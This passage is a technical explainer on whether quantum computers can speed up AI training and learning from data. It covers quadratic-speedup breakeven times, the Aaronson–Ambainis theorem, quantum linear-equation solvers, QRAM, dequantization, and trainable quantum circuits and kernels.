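Both papers compare future quantum computers with chips that are now old. Nvidia's B200 does 1,125 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds a second, about twice as many as the special-purpose chip that Hoefler and colleagues imagined. Against one B200, the 58 days become about four months, and against 100,000 of them, about 32,000 years. Low-precision arithmetic helps the quantum computer a little, because the number of Toffoli gates in a multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. By the same method as before, a 4-bit multiplication takes 32 gates instead of 200, so the quantum computer could do about 69,000 a second, compared with about 4,500 trillion for a B200.

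Estimates for quantum hardware have become more optimistic too. Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, assume the same physical error rate as Babbush and colleagues, one in a thousand, but their most optimistic physical gate time is 20 nanoseconds. At that speed, a round of error checking takes 280 nanoseconds instead of a microsecond. They also assume there are enough factories to prepare the special states in advance. A logical gate that needs these states would then take about 30 rounds instead of 165, or around 8 microseconds.

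That is 20 times faster than the 170 microseconds above. For a quadratic speedup, T* shrinks with the square of the improvement, so it becomes 400 times shorter. In the generous example with 3,000 cores, it drops from 304 days to 18 hours. For simulated annealing with the classical side running a thousand times faster, it drops from 880 years to about two. This does weaken the 2021 argument, but annealing parallelises so well that a millionfold classical speedup is achievable in practice, and the breakeven time would then still be 2,200 years.

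Babbush and colleagues anticipated this reply and calculated the effect of faster gates. Gates 100 times faster than theirs would leave quadratic speedups difficult but no longer hopeless. Gates 1,000 times faster would improve the prospects much more, cutting the break-even time for annealing to 7.7 hours against classical computing sped up a thousandfold, but they thought this would take a significant breakthrough. Better codes also face a theoretical limit. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead* (2026) shows that the extra qubits and time needed for error correction, taken together, must grow as calculations get larger. This still allows large improvements at the sizes people care about.

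### Can quantum computers work in parallel too?

Adding quantum computers speeds up a search, but less efficiently than adding classical processors does. If 100 quantum computers divide up a Grover search of an unsorted list, each searches a hundredth of the list. They finish only 10 times sooner, because the running time depends on the square root of the list's length. A hundred classical processors would finish 100 times sooner. The formula therefore implies that T* stays the same only if every additional processor core is matched by another complete quantum computer.

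*Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) examined fleets of this kind. Bitcoin miners feed guesses into a scrambling function until one gives a suitable result, which is the closest problem in industry to a pure Grover problem. Conventional mining hardware was still faster and cost less. The paper also cites two other groups who reached similar conclusions about quadratic speedups, one for search in general and one for attacks on a type of encryption.

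Quantum computers have better prospects on tasks that classical computers can't easily divide. If 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole task more than 100 times faster. In Babbush and colleagues' generous example with 3,000 cores, that limit would cut the breakeven time from 304 days to about 10, even with their slow gates. Hoefler and colleagues considered an extreme case in which a chip could perform only one operation per clock cycle, making it about 100,000 times slower. Even then, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would overtake the chip within their time limit only if each call contained no more than several thousand 16-bit operations. AI training is a poor candidate because, although its steps must happen in order, each one consists of an enormous number of multiplications that can happen at the same time.

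A quantum computer could also be useful for saving electricity, which is scarce. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that for Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, a quantum computer would start to save energy at 45 qubits and time at about 57. But the quantum Fourier transform has an exponential speedup, and it leaves its result in amplitudes that nobody can read out in full. Babbush and colleagues expect their conclusion about quadratic speedups to hold for energy too.

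### Attempts to beat the quadratic limit

The strongest challenge comes from Incudini and Mazzola, who accept that quadratic speedups are too small and try to get a larger one. Their task is sampling, which here means drawing settings of many interacting switches at random, with low-energy settings much more likely than others. The usual classical method repeatedly proposes a change to the current setting, then accepts or rejects it. Earlier quantum versions sped up this process quadratically but kept the classical proposals. Incudini and Mazzola also use the quantum computer to generate the proposals, by simulating a quantum system. This lets the method explore the possible settings much more efficiently, and the two gains together give roughly a sixth-power speedup.

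With 20-nanosecond gates, they estimate that the breakeven time falls from about 1,000 years for the earlier quantum method to less than a day. They calculated the speedup exactly for problems of 3 to 10 switches, then extrapolated the trend to 50 and beyond. They also compare the quantum computer with a single classical chip running one chain of proposals. The best classical method draws each proposal without regard to the current setting, so many chips could evaluate proposals in parallel. That would matter less than usual because, with a sixth-power speedup, a classical rival a thousand times faster would lengthen the breakeven time only fourfold under the formula. The more serious doubt is whether the trend continues to larger problems. If it does, the method could help with some statistical models, but it is not a way to train today's language models.

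*Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) is also encouraging, though it requires a lot of hardware. It estimates that a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits could overtake parallel classical solvers within a few hours on a logic puzzle with 179 true-or-false variables. With 233 variables, it would take 82 hours and be 100 times faster than the classical solvers. The paper considers settings of the algorithm with quadratic, cubic and quartic speedups, so it doesn't clearly counter the case against quadratic ones.

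Simulating quantum physics looks much easier by comparison. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that 370,000 physical qubits could simulate a chain of 100 interacting quantum particles in about two hours, while a leading classical method would need about 100 years. The input is a short description of the chain, the output is a few measured properties, and the amount of classical computation needed rises steeply as the chain gets longer.

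### An exponential speedup for training?

Liu and colleagues proposed an exponential speedup for training itself. They suggested rewriting many steps of training as one huge set of linear equations, which a quantum algorithm could solve in a time that barely grows with the number of parameters. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) estimated the runtime of the whole procedure in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*. They assumed that a resource-intensive quantum gate takes only 10 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the time in Hoefler and colleagues' comparison, and that the classical computer does only a billion operations a second.

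They added up the running time one stage at a time. If the quantum computer only has to solve the equations, it overtakes a classical solver at about 1,000 parameters, although the calculation takes around 30 years. The answer is then still a quantum state, which each measurement destroys. Extracting just the 100 largest weights takes about 10 billion repetitions, which raises the breakeven point to a million parameters and the running time to 10¹⁹ seconds, or 300 billion years. To beat ordinary training, rather than a classical solver for the same equations, the quantum method needs a model with more than 10²⁰ parameters, a billion times as many as the hundred-billion-parameter example.

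These running times may be too pessimistic, because Wolf and colleagues had to base them on an older solver that scales worse than the one Liu and colleagues had in mind. But even with a better solver, a classical computer would first have to calculate the gradient, meaning how the error changes with each parameter, to set up the equations. The time this takes grows in proportion to the model's size. The quantum method does this once for every 100 times that ordinary training does, so even if the quantum part took no time, training would be at most about 100 times faster, rather than exponentially faster.

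### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Quadratic speedups are mostly too small to be useful, so it matters where larger ones are possible. In 2008 Scott Aaronson proposed a conjecture, developed with Andris Ambainis, which implies that exponential speedups are impossible for yes-or-no questions about most random data. Turturean proved it in November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

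In computing, the theorem applies to queries, meaning looks at a long string of 0s and 1s. A classical computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions in superposition. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes *T* looks and then answers yes or no, with a probability of yes that depends on the string. Turturean shows that a classical algorithm can estimate this probability to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of the possible strings, with at most (4*T*)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸ looks. If *T* doubles, this limit rises 256-fold, however long the string is. This rules out an exponential quantum speedup, measured in looks, on most strings.

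The classical algorithm relies on a fact from 1998: after *T* looks, the probability of a yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, in which no term multiplies more than 2*T* bits together. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with the polynomial

0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Each of the other bits has an influence of 0.02 or less. A classical computer that reads only *x*₄ can therefore narrow the value to between 0.1 and 0.4 if the bit is 0, or between 0.6 and 0.9 if it is 1.

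The classical algorithm reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until what remains hardly varies. The theorem guarantees that there is always an influential bit to read unless the polynomial is already almost constant. Without that guarantee, the method could fail on a quantum algorithm whose answer depended slightly on millions of bits and strongly on none. Two examples show why such an algorithm is hard to construct. The average of a million random bits depends equally on all of them, but it is nearly always close to ½, so a classical computer can guess it without reading any. The majority vote of a million bits is hard to guess and has no influential bit, but its polynomial has terms that multiply a huge number of bits, so a quantum computer would also need to look at the input a huge number of times.

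In this sense, large speedups need structure. Shor's factoring method works on a string with a repeating pattern, which almost no random string has. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, point out that the result also covers questions that make sense only for some strings. If those strings are a sizeable share of all strings, a classical computer can answer for most of them without exponentially more looks than a quantum computer, so the pattern behind an exponential speedup has to be rare.

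### How an AI system found the proof

Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for several special kinds of polynomial, but their guarantees for general polynomials weakened exponentially as the degree rose. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson reports that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew an attempted proof after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw.

Turturean, who works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built a system in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed ideas and tested them. The system wrote its first complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The first version guaranteed an influence of at least (variance/degree)²², and the system later improved the exponent to 11 and then to 7.

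The proof centers on certificates, where a certificate for a string is a set of its bits that settles the answer, whatever the other bits are. Any certificate for yes and any certificate for no must share a bit on which they disagree, because otherwise a single string could satisfy both. If all certificates are small, some bits must appear in many of them, which suggests that those bits are influential. The proof makes this precise with fractional certificates, which give each bit a weight instead of including or excluding it. Earlier work had shown that the total weight needed is at most about the square of the polynomial's degree. The proof adds an inequality showing that if the total weight is small, some bit must be influential. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) has since given a shorter argument.

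### What the theorem leaves open

After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that hardly anyone in the field believed in. The theorem doesn't affect factoring, whose input is far from random, or simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally don't involve looking things up in a string.

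The theorem also applies only to questions with a yes-or-no answer. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem with a longer answer for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer looks, even when the data are random. Training a neural network produces a very long answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

The limit on classical looks is extremely loose. For *T* = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1 for both ε and δ, it is about 7 × 10³⁴. It therefore also allows smaller speedups, including the quartic ones that look practical in Babbush and colleagues' table. For questions that have an answer for every possible string, an earlier result by Aaronson and others had already limited the speedup to quartic.

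Unlike random strings, text and images are full of patterns, and the theorem leaves open whether a quantum computer could exploit some of them. Anyone who claims an exponential speedup on such data, at least for yes-or-no questions, has to explain which pattern the quantum computer uses and why a classical computer can't use it too.

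## Do quantum algorithms learn faster from ordinary data?

Since 2008, researchers have proposed quantum algorithms for learning from text, images, customer records and other ordinary data, many with claimed exponential speedups. These algorithms are attractive because a few dozen qubits can encode a list of billions of numbers in their amplitudes. Most of the claimed speedups shrank when researchers included the time needed to load the data, or found classical algorithms that did nearly as well with comparable access to the data. Some speedups remain, mainly for data with an unusual structure.

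### Solving linear equations

Much of this work builds on the algorithm in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008). It applies to *N* linear equations with *N* unknowns, written *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a table (matrix) of known numbers, *b* is a list of known numbers and *x* is the list of unknowns. Fitting a line to data and many other statistical tasks require solving such equations. A classical computer needs at least *N* steps, because it has to write out all *N* unknowns. The number of quantum steps can grow only with log *N*, because the algorithm stores *b* and *x* in the amplitudes of about log₂ *N* qubits and never writes them out.

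Two equations are enough to show how it works:

0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ = 1

0.25*x*₁ + 0.75*x*₂ = 0

A matrix like this one has special directions, called eigenvectors, which it stretches or shrinks without turning. It leaves (1, 1) unchanged and halves (1, −1), so the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are 1 and 0.5. To solve the equations, split *b* = (1, 0) into ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) and divide each part by its eigenvalue. The result is ½(1, 1) + (1, −1), or (1.5, −0.5). The quantum computer does the same in four steps:

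1. It loads *b* into the amplitudes of its qubits.
2. It lets the qubits evolve under rules set by *A*. Each eigenvector part changes at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue, and interference turns this rate into a number stored in some extra qubits.
3. It rotates one more qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue. Here that makes 0.5 for the first part and 1 for the second.
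4. It erases the stored eigenvalues and measures the rotated qubit. If the result is 1, which has a 62.5% chance here, the remaining amplitudes are proportional to *x*. Otherwise it starts again.

The final amplitudes are in the ratio 1.5 to −0.5, so a measurement points to *x*₁ 90% of the time and to *x*₂ 10% of the time. The user never sees the numbers themselves, but some questions can be answered without them. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a solution in which every unknown is 1 or −1. The output is then enough to estimate what fraction are −1.

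### The fine print

The speedup is exponential only if four conditions hold, according to Aaronson's *Read the fine print* (Nature Physics, 2015). The computer must be able to load *b* quickly. The matrix must have few non-zero entries in each row, or some other structure that makes step 2 fast. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, must not be too large. Finally, the user must need only a statistic about *x*, because finding a particular entry generally takes about *N* repetitions of the whole algorithm.

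Aaronson puts the quantum algorithm's running time at roughly log(*N*) × κ × *s* / ε, where *N* is the number of equations, κ is the condition number, *s* is the number of non-zero entries per row and ε is the permitted error. For a large class of matrices, a standard classical method takes about *N* × *s* × √κ × log(1/ε). With a billion equations, *s* = 10, κ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 30 million quantum steps and 1.5 trillion classical ones.

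Even this 50,000-fold reduction doesn't make the quantum computer faster than the A100-class chip. On the imagined quantum computer from the previous section, which takes 10 microseconds per gate, 30 million gates in a row would take five minutes. The chip would need about five seconds, mostly to read the matrix from memory about 150 times. The quantum computer would match the chip's speed at somewhat under a hundred billion equations, if each step took only one gate and the data were already in place.

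*Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) later reduced the running time's dependence on precision from a power of 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). This improvement applies to preparing the output state, not to reading it. Estimating a statistic to within ε still requires running the algorithm at least about 1/ε times.

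Harrow and colleagues also gave strong evidence that classical computers can't solve some sets of linear equations quickly. They showed how to turn any quantum calculation, including Shor's factoring method, into a set of linear equations, so a classical algorithm that solved all such sets quickly could also quickly simulate any quantum computer. But Aaronson points out that these equations are extremely artificial, and that the speedup comes from the quantum algorithm they encode.

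Aaronson knew of just one attempt to meet all four conditions in a practical application, a calculation of how radio waves scatter off smooth objects. The calculation avoids the loading problem because the computer can work out the matrix from a short description of the object. But the researchers couldn't rule out an equally fast classical method. Learning from a large collection of data is harder, because records such as a company's sales can't be generated from a short formula.

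### Can quantum memory solve the loading problem?

The usual answer to the problem of loading ordinary data is QRAM, a proposed memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition. Given a superposition of addresses, it returns the same superposition with the stored value attached to each address. In the best-known design, the address steers a signal through a tree of switches to one of *N* memory cells. An ordinary memory uses only the switches on a single path, about log₂ *N*, but a query in superposition can follow every path at once, so all the switches have to be ready to respond.

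In most quantum computers, a gate is an action such as a laser pulse, not a component on the chip that works by itself. Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, call a memory active if it needs outside control for each query. An active QRAM holding *N* bits of arbitrary data needs at least about *N* gates per query, even if many run at the same time. If it held the earlier example model's parameters, a single query would take the imagined quantum computer at least 27 minutes, as long as reading all the parameters.

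More qubits could shorten the wait, but an error-corrected QRAM needs classical processors to find and fix the errors in each qubit, so a memory with a trillion entries needs something like a trillion processors. Jaques and Rattew point out that, in about the time of one QRAM query, those processors could instead multiply the whole stored matrix by a list of numbers. For a broad family of matrix problems, the quantum algorithm needs at least as many queries as the classical one needs multiplications, so the quantum computer has no advantage over the classical processors that control it.

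They found one possible exception, for sparse matrices so large that wiring limits the classical processors but not so large that signal delays matter. The argument doesn't apply to small look-up tables. Algorithms for factoring and chemistry use tables of roughly 30,000 to 30 million bits to avoid repeating demanding calculations, and their designers already count all the resources needed to read them.

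Ordinary memory chips also use power for every stored bit, because they have to keep refreshing their cells. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) notes that such memory still usually draws less power than the processor it serves. A QRAM with similarly low power use would be "practically passive", and Zhang, Rattew and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Qubits*, consider this one of the most feasible routes to a useful speedup.

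A passive QRAM would answer a query without outside control. Jaques and Rattew thought this unlikely with the designs they surveyed, but *Scalable Passive QRAM* (Jain, Dalzell and Hann, 2026) has since provided a blueprint for one. In this design, the manufacturer builds fixed interactions between the qubits into the device. The user sets the address qubits and excites a "start" qubit, and the system then evolves by itself until the answer appears at a known time. The energy per query grows only with log *N*, and the time with the square of log *N*. Imperfections do limited damage because an error in one branch of the tree hardly affects the others.

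Jain and colleagues, who work at Amazon's quantum computing centre, estimate that a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across could hold about 500 megabytes. The example model's parameters would fill about 370 such wafers. The estimate assumes that engineers can connect distant parts of the device and keep it at about 14 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Even then, individual queries could fail nearly 10% of the time. Recent superconducting experiments, which used active control, have reached only four and eight bits of data.

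Connecting such a noisy memory to an error-corrected computer raises another problem. The best known method combines many imperfect queries into a reliable one, but it has to rewrite the memory after each attempt, depending on the measurement result. This rewriting is purely classical, but the work it takes grows in proportion to *N*. Jain and colleagues accept that they have therefore not fully justified the assumption behind many algorithms that QRAM needs few resources. But their blueprint does weaken the argument that the quantum part of the memory must need too many.

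### How Ewin Tang's algorithm removed an exponential speedup

Leaving aside the resources QRAM requires, the quantum recommendation system that Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described in March 2016 seemed to satisfy all the conditions for a quantum speedup. It starts with a table of numbers showing how much each user likes each product. The algorithm assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of taste explain most of it, and picks a product that a given user is likely to enjoy. With *m* users and *n* products, its running time grows only with the logarithm of *mn*, while the running time of every classical method then known grew in proportion to *m* and *n*.

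Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum recommendation algorithm. Aaronson recalls in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that Tang tried for a year, then found that the proof wouldn't work because a fast classical algorithm existed. Tang published that algorithm at 18 in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). Finding a classical algorithm that nearly matches a claimed quantum speedup has since been called dequantization.

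The way Kerenidis and Prakash stored their data also helps classical computers. Suppose a user's scores for four products are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The squares of these scores are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 1. The computer stores the squares at the bottom of a tree, with the sums of neighbouring pairs (0.8 and 0.2) above them and the total at the top. A quantum computer can use the tree to load the scores into amplitudes quickly. But a classical computer can use the same tree to pick a product at random. Starting at the top, it goes left with probability 0.8, then chooses the first product with probability 0.64/0.8. It therefore picks the first product 64% of the time, which is also the probability of getting that product by measuring the quantum state. With a million products, each pick takes about 20 steps.

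A classical computer can also use random picks of this kind to compare two lists. Multiplying the user's scores entry by entry with a second list, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and adding the results gives 0.9. The computer can estimate this number by picking entries from the tree and averaging the ratio of the second list's entry to the first's. The ratios are 0.625, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5, and their average, weighted by the chance of picking each entry, is also 0.9. The number of picks needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the lists. Aaronson had already noticed in 2015 that this made one quantum method for sorting data into clusters at most quadratically faster than classical sampling.

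Tang applied the idea to the whole table. The algorithm picks some rows, favouring those with large entries, and then picks columns within them. This leaves a small table whose size doesn't depend on the number of users or products. If a few patterns of taste explain the full table, they also show up in the small one, where a classical computer can find them directly. The algorithm uses these patterns to predict the user's scores, and picks a product from the predicted scores without writing out the full list.

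The first version was impractical. Its guaranteed running time grew with the 12th power of both the rank and 1/ε, so a rank of 10 and an error ε of 0.1 gave a factor of 10²⁴. Aaronson expected it to run much faster than the guarantee, and later versions lowered the exponents. In *Research statement*, Tang counts nine of the most notable quantum machine-learning algorithms that lost their exponential speedups in this way. They all relied on patterns in the data that were strong and simple enough for a measurement to reveal, and a small sample can also reveal patterns that strong.

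Tang suggests that in future comparisons, if a quantum algorithm starts with data already loaded into amplitudes, the classical algorithm should be able to sample from the same data. This seems fair because the same tree data structure supports both.

### The speedups that survive dequantization

Quantum algorithms that lose their exponential speedup can still have a large polynomial one. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) works out how large it can be in terms of a number ρ, whose square is roughly the number of independent patterns that matter in the matrix. For linear equations with a fixed condition number and accuracy, the quantum algorithm needs about ρ queries and the best classical algorithms need about ρ⁴. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no classical algorithm with sampling access can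 beat ρ⁴ by more than a logarithmic factor. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main result, and the team at JPMorganChase spent much of its effort making the proof understandable.

Quartic speedups looked practical in the previous section's breakeven table, but the comparison assumes that every query takes the same amount of work. For a million equations in which every pattern matters, ρ is about 1,000, so the quantum computer makes about 1,000 queries, while a classical computer has to read more or less the whole matrix of 10¹² entries. With an active QRAM, each query takes at least 10¹² gates, so the total is at least 10¹⁵, a thousand times the number of entries the classical computer has to read. With a passive QRAM, the comparison is closer. The A100-class chip could read the entire matrix in 1.6 seconds at 16 bits per entry, so the quantum computer would have to finish each query within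 1.6 milliseconds to match a single reading.

For low-rank data, the quartic gap hardly matters. If ten patterns explain the data, ρ is about 3, and the formulas give about 3 quantum queries against 100 classical ones. The advantage therefore depends on data that have many important patterns and can't be compressed. It also depends on a fast, cheap QRAM.

Exponential speedups can remain possible when a pattern is visible only in a signal's frequencies, which a Fourier transform extracts. A recording of three pure notes contains just three frequencies, but its value is non-zero at almost every moment, so picking out the loudest moments does little to identify the notes. Aaronson describes a task in which a computer must compare one list of *n* numbers with the Fourier transform of another. A classical computer needs at least about √*n*/log *n* steps, whereas a quantum computer needs only about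 log *n*. The proof assumes that each list looks random by itself, and the quantum computer also needs lists without large peaks.

*Measurement-Based Uncomputation from an Error Correction Perspective* (2026) relies on the same gap for smooth signals, pointing out that nobody knows a general way for a classical computer to sample their frequencies quickly, though this doesn't prove that no such way exists. Classical methods can already find the frequencies quickly when a signal contains only a few exact ones, so finding the notes in the example would not need a quantum computer.

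Another approach is to start with little data and compute a lot from it. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed estimating the number of holes and voids in a cloud of *n* points, using only the distances between them. Fifty points have 1,225 distances but about 10¹⁵ possible groups of points. The algorithm handles these groups in superposition and searches for those in which all the points are close together. If there are only a billion of these, the search takes about 1,000 rounds. If they are much rarer, as Aaronson expects in many practical cases, the time can grow exponentially with *n*.

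Researchers keep developing classical methods to compete with candidates like these. *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) develops a classical, sampling-based alternative to a quantum algorithm that chooses useful random features of the data for a learning program. A different proposal, quantum oracle sketching, does not use QRAM and aims to save memory instead of time.

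### Trainable quantum circuits

Trainable quantum circuits, often called quantum neural networks, have gates with adjustable angles that act like a neural network's parameters. They aren't designed to speed up an existing calculation. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. The quantum computer encodes an example, such as a small image, in the state of its qubits and applies the adjustable gates. It then measures the result many times and takes the average as the circuit's prediction. A classical program compares the prediction with the right answer, changes the angles to reduce the error, and repeats the process.

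Working out how to adjust the angles takes many runs. For common gates, the effect of one angle is half the difference between the predictions with that angle shifted a quarter turn forward and a quarter turn backward. A circuit with a million angles therefore needs two million settings for a single training step on one example. Estimating each prediction to within about 1% takes around 10,000 measurements. At an optimistic one microsecond per run, the step would take about five and a half hours. An ordinary neural network computes the effects of all its parameters in a single backward pass.

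Large circuits have a worse problem. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that when a circuit's angles are random and it has enough gates, the effect of changing any one angle shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call this a barren plateau, because almost every direction looks flat. A typical random circuit spreads its state evenly over all 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits. The average measurement result is then almost the same whatever the angles are, just as the average of a huge number of coin tosses is almost always close to one half.

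With n qubits, changing one angle typically has an effect of around 1/√(2ⁿ). The computer needs about 2ⁿ runs to distinguish that effect from random variation in the measurements and learn which way to turn the angle. That is about a thousand runs for 10 qubits and about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits, which would take about 36 years at one microsecond per run. Better hardware doesn't remove the problem, because the problem appears even without errors. Noise can also cause barren plateaus.

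Some designs avoid barren plateaus. One uses few layers of gates, connects only neighbouring qubits and measures them one at a time. After five layers, the measurement of one qubit can depend on at most ten qubits, so the effect of each angle stays large. But ten qubits have only 1,024 amplitudes, which a laptop can calculate easily. Other designs build in a symmetry that keeps the state within a small part of the possible states, where a classical computer can often simulate it.

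Marco Cerezo and colleagues generalized from these examples in 2023. They examined the standard designs that provably avoid barren plateaus and argued that the property that makes these designs trainable also lets a classical computer simulate them. In some cases, the classical computer first needs a limited set of measurements from a quantum computer. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) compares this to dequantization, because a strict limit on the circuit, like low-rank data, can make a quantum processor unnecessary.

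This is a pattern in the known designs, and no theorem extends it to every possible circuit. Elies Gil-Fuster and colleagues have constructed circuits that are trainable and, under standard assumptions, hard to imitate classically, though only for specially designed tasks. A good initial guess might also place a circuit in one of the few regions where the landscape isn't flat. Ordinary neural networks worked long before anyone could explain why, and quantum ones might too, but there will be little evidence for that until larger machines exist.

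### Tests against ordinary models

The available evidence comes mostly from small tests. In 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu compared 12 popular quantum models with standard classical ones on 160 datasets, some based on handwritten digits and others artificial. The datasets came from six kinds of task, all of which involved sorting examples into two classes. Overall, the classical models did better, even though they weren't specially tuned to the tasks.

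They also removed the gates that create entanglement, the quantum links between qubits that make large circuits hard to simulate. The simplified models often did as well as the originals or better. Without entanglement, a classical computer can simulate each qubit separately, so these models didn't need a quantum computer. The tests used small simulated circuits, and large ones might behave differently. But the results show that earlier reports of success on similar tasks are weak evidence for a quantum advantage.

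One response has been to improve how data enters the circuit. Hur (2026), in *When Quantum Meets AI*, trains a classical neural network to turn each image into rotation angles, so that the two classes produce quantum states that are easy to tell apart. In tests on IBM's quantum computers, a four-qubit version learned to separate handwritten zeros from ones. Eight-qubit simulations were tested on 2,115 digits and 2,000 pictures of clothing that were not in the training data. The method made the classes easier to separate and helped the quantum classifier learn.

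These tests compare ways of loading data into a quantum circuit, so they can't show that the circuit itself is better than a classical classifier. Simple classical programs already separate zeros from ones with almost no mistakes. In this design, the classical network also does more of the processing than the quantum circuit, whose eight qubits have only 256 amplitudes.

### A learning problem with a provable quantum advantage

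Quantum computers can also measure how similar two examples are and leave the classification to a classical program. The quantum computer encodes each example as a quantum state and estimates how much the two states overlap. This similarity score is called a quantum kernel. The classical program uses the scores for all pairs of training examples to find a boundary between the classes, so the circuit doesn't need training. However, a million examples require scores for 500 billion pairs. Kernels also have their own version of a barren plateau. Two typical random states of 50 qubits have an overlap of about 10⁻¹⁵, so nearly every pair of examples looks equally different.

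Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme designed a task in 2020 on which a quantum kernel has a clear advantage. A small version puts the numbers 1 to 10 in a sequence that starts with 1. Each later number is double the one before, minus 11 if doubling gives more than 10: 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6. The first five numbers belong to class A and the last five to class B. In the usual order from 1 to 10, the classes run A, A, B, A, A, B, B, A, B, B, which looks random. A number's place in the sequence is called its discrete logarithm. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast classical way to find it, and some encryption depends on that difficulty.

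The quantum kernel represents each number as a superposition of itself and the next few numbers in the sequence. With runs of three, 4 becomes a superposition of 4, 8 and 5, while 8 becomes a superposition of 8, 5 and 10. They share two of their three numbers, so their similarity is (2/3)², or about 0.44. The number 7 becomes a superposition of 7, 3 and 6, which shares no numbers with 4's superposition, so their similarity is zero. The kernel therefore gives higher similarity scores to numbers that are close in the hidden sequence, and a simple boundary can separate the classes. The superpositions are prepared using a method related to Shor's factoring algorithm.

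Liu, Arunachalam and Temme proved that the quantum method reaches high accuracy even though it can only estimate the similarities from a limited number of measurements. They also proved that no efficient classical method can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that discrete logarithms are hard for classical computers, which is widely accepted but unproven. Under that assumption, a quantum computer can have an exponential advantage in learning from classical data, but the advantage here comes from a number pattern that the researchers built into the data. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in text or photographs, and people's writing is unlikely to depend on discrete logarithms.

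### Proposals for large neural networks

Some researchers have returned to linear algebra and tried to apply it to the networks that AI companies use. The exponential speedup for training discussed in the previous section comes from a proposal by Junyu Liu and colleagues. It assumes that the network is sparse, with most of its connections removed, and that training uses small steps and is dissipative, meaning that small disturbances to the parameters die out as training continues. Under these assumptions, the running time grows with the square of the number of training steps but only slowly with the number of parameters.

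The team tested these assumptions on classical models with 7 million to 103 million parameters. They found that a quantum speedup might be possible early in training, after a classical computer had removed the less important connections. The quantum computer would have to output its parameters and reload them from time to time, which is feasible only if few of them matter. Today's largest language models have a trillion parameters or more, roughly ten thousand times as many as the largest model in that test, and developers usually train them without removing most of their connections. Wolf and colleagues estimate that such a method needs more than 10²⁰ parameters to beat ordinary training, which also makes a practical use hard to see.

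Running a trained network on a quantum computer also raises the problem of memory. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* acknowledges that many applications of quantum linear algebra lose their speedup if the QRAM is active. It adds that an error-corrected QRAM built from ordinary quantum circuits has to be active, because each qubit needs classical processing to correct its errors. The proposal therefore depends on building either a low-overhead memory of the kind Jain and colleagues describe or one whose overhead is small enough to ignore.

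A more modest use of quantum computing is to speed up attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others in the text. For a text of *n* tokens, attention makes about *n*² comparisons. In 2023, Yeqi Gao and colleagues proposed using Grover search when only *k* of the comparisons for each token matter. The search finds them in about √(*nk*) steps instead of *n*. If a text has a million tokens and 100 comparisons matter for each, the search takes about 10,000 steps per token instead of a million.

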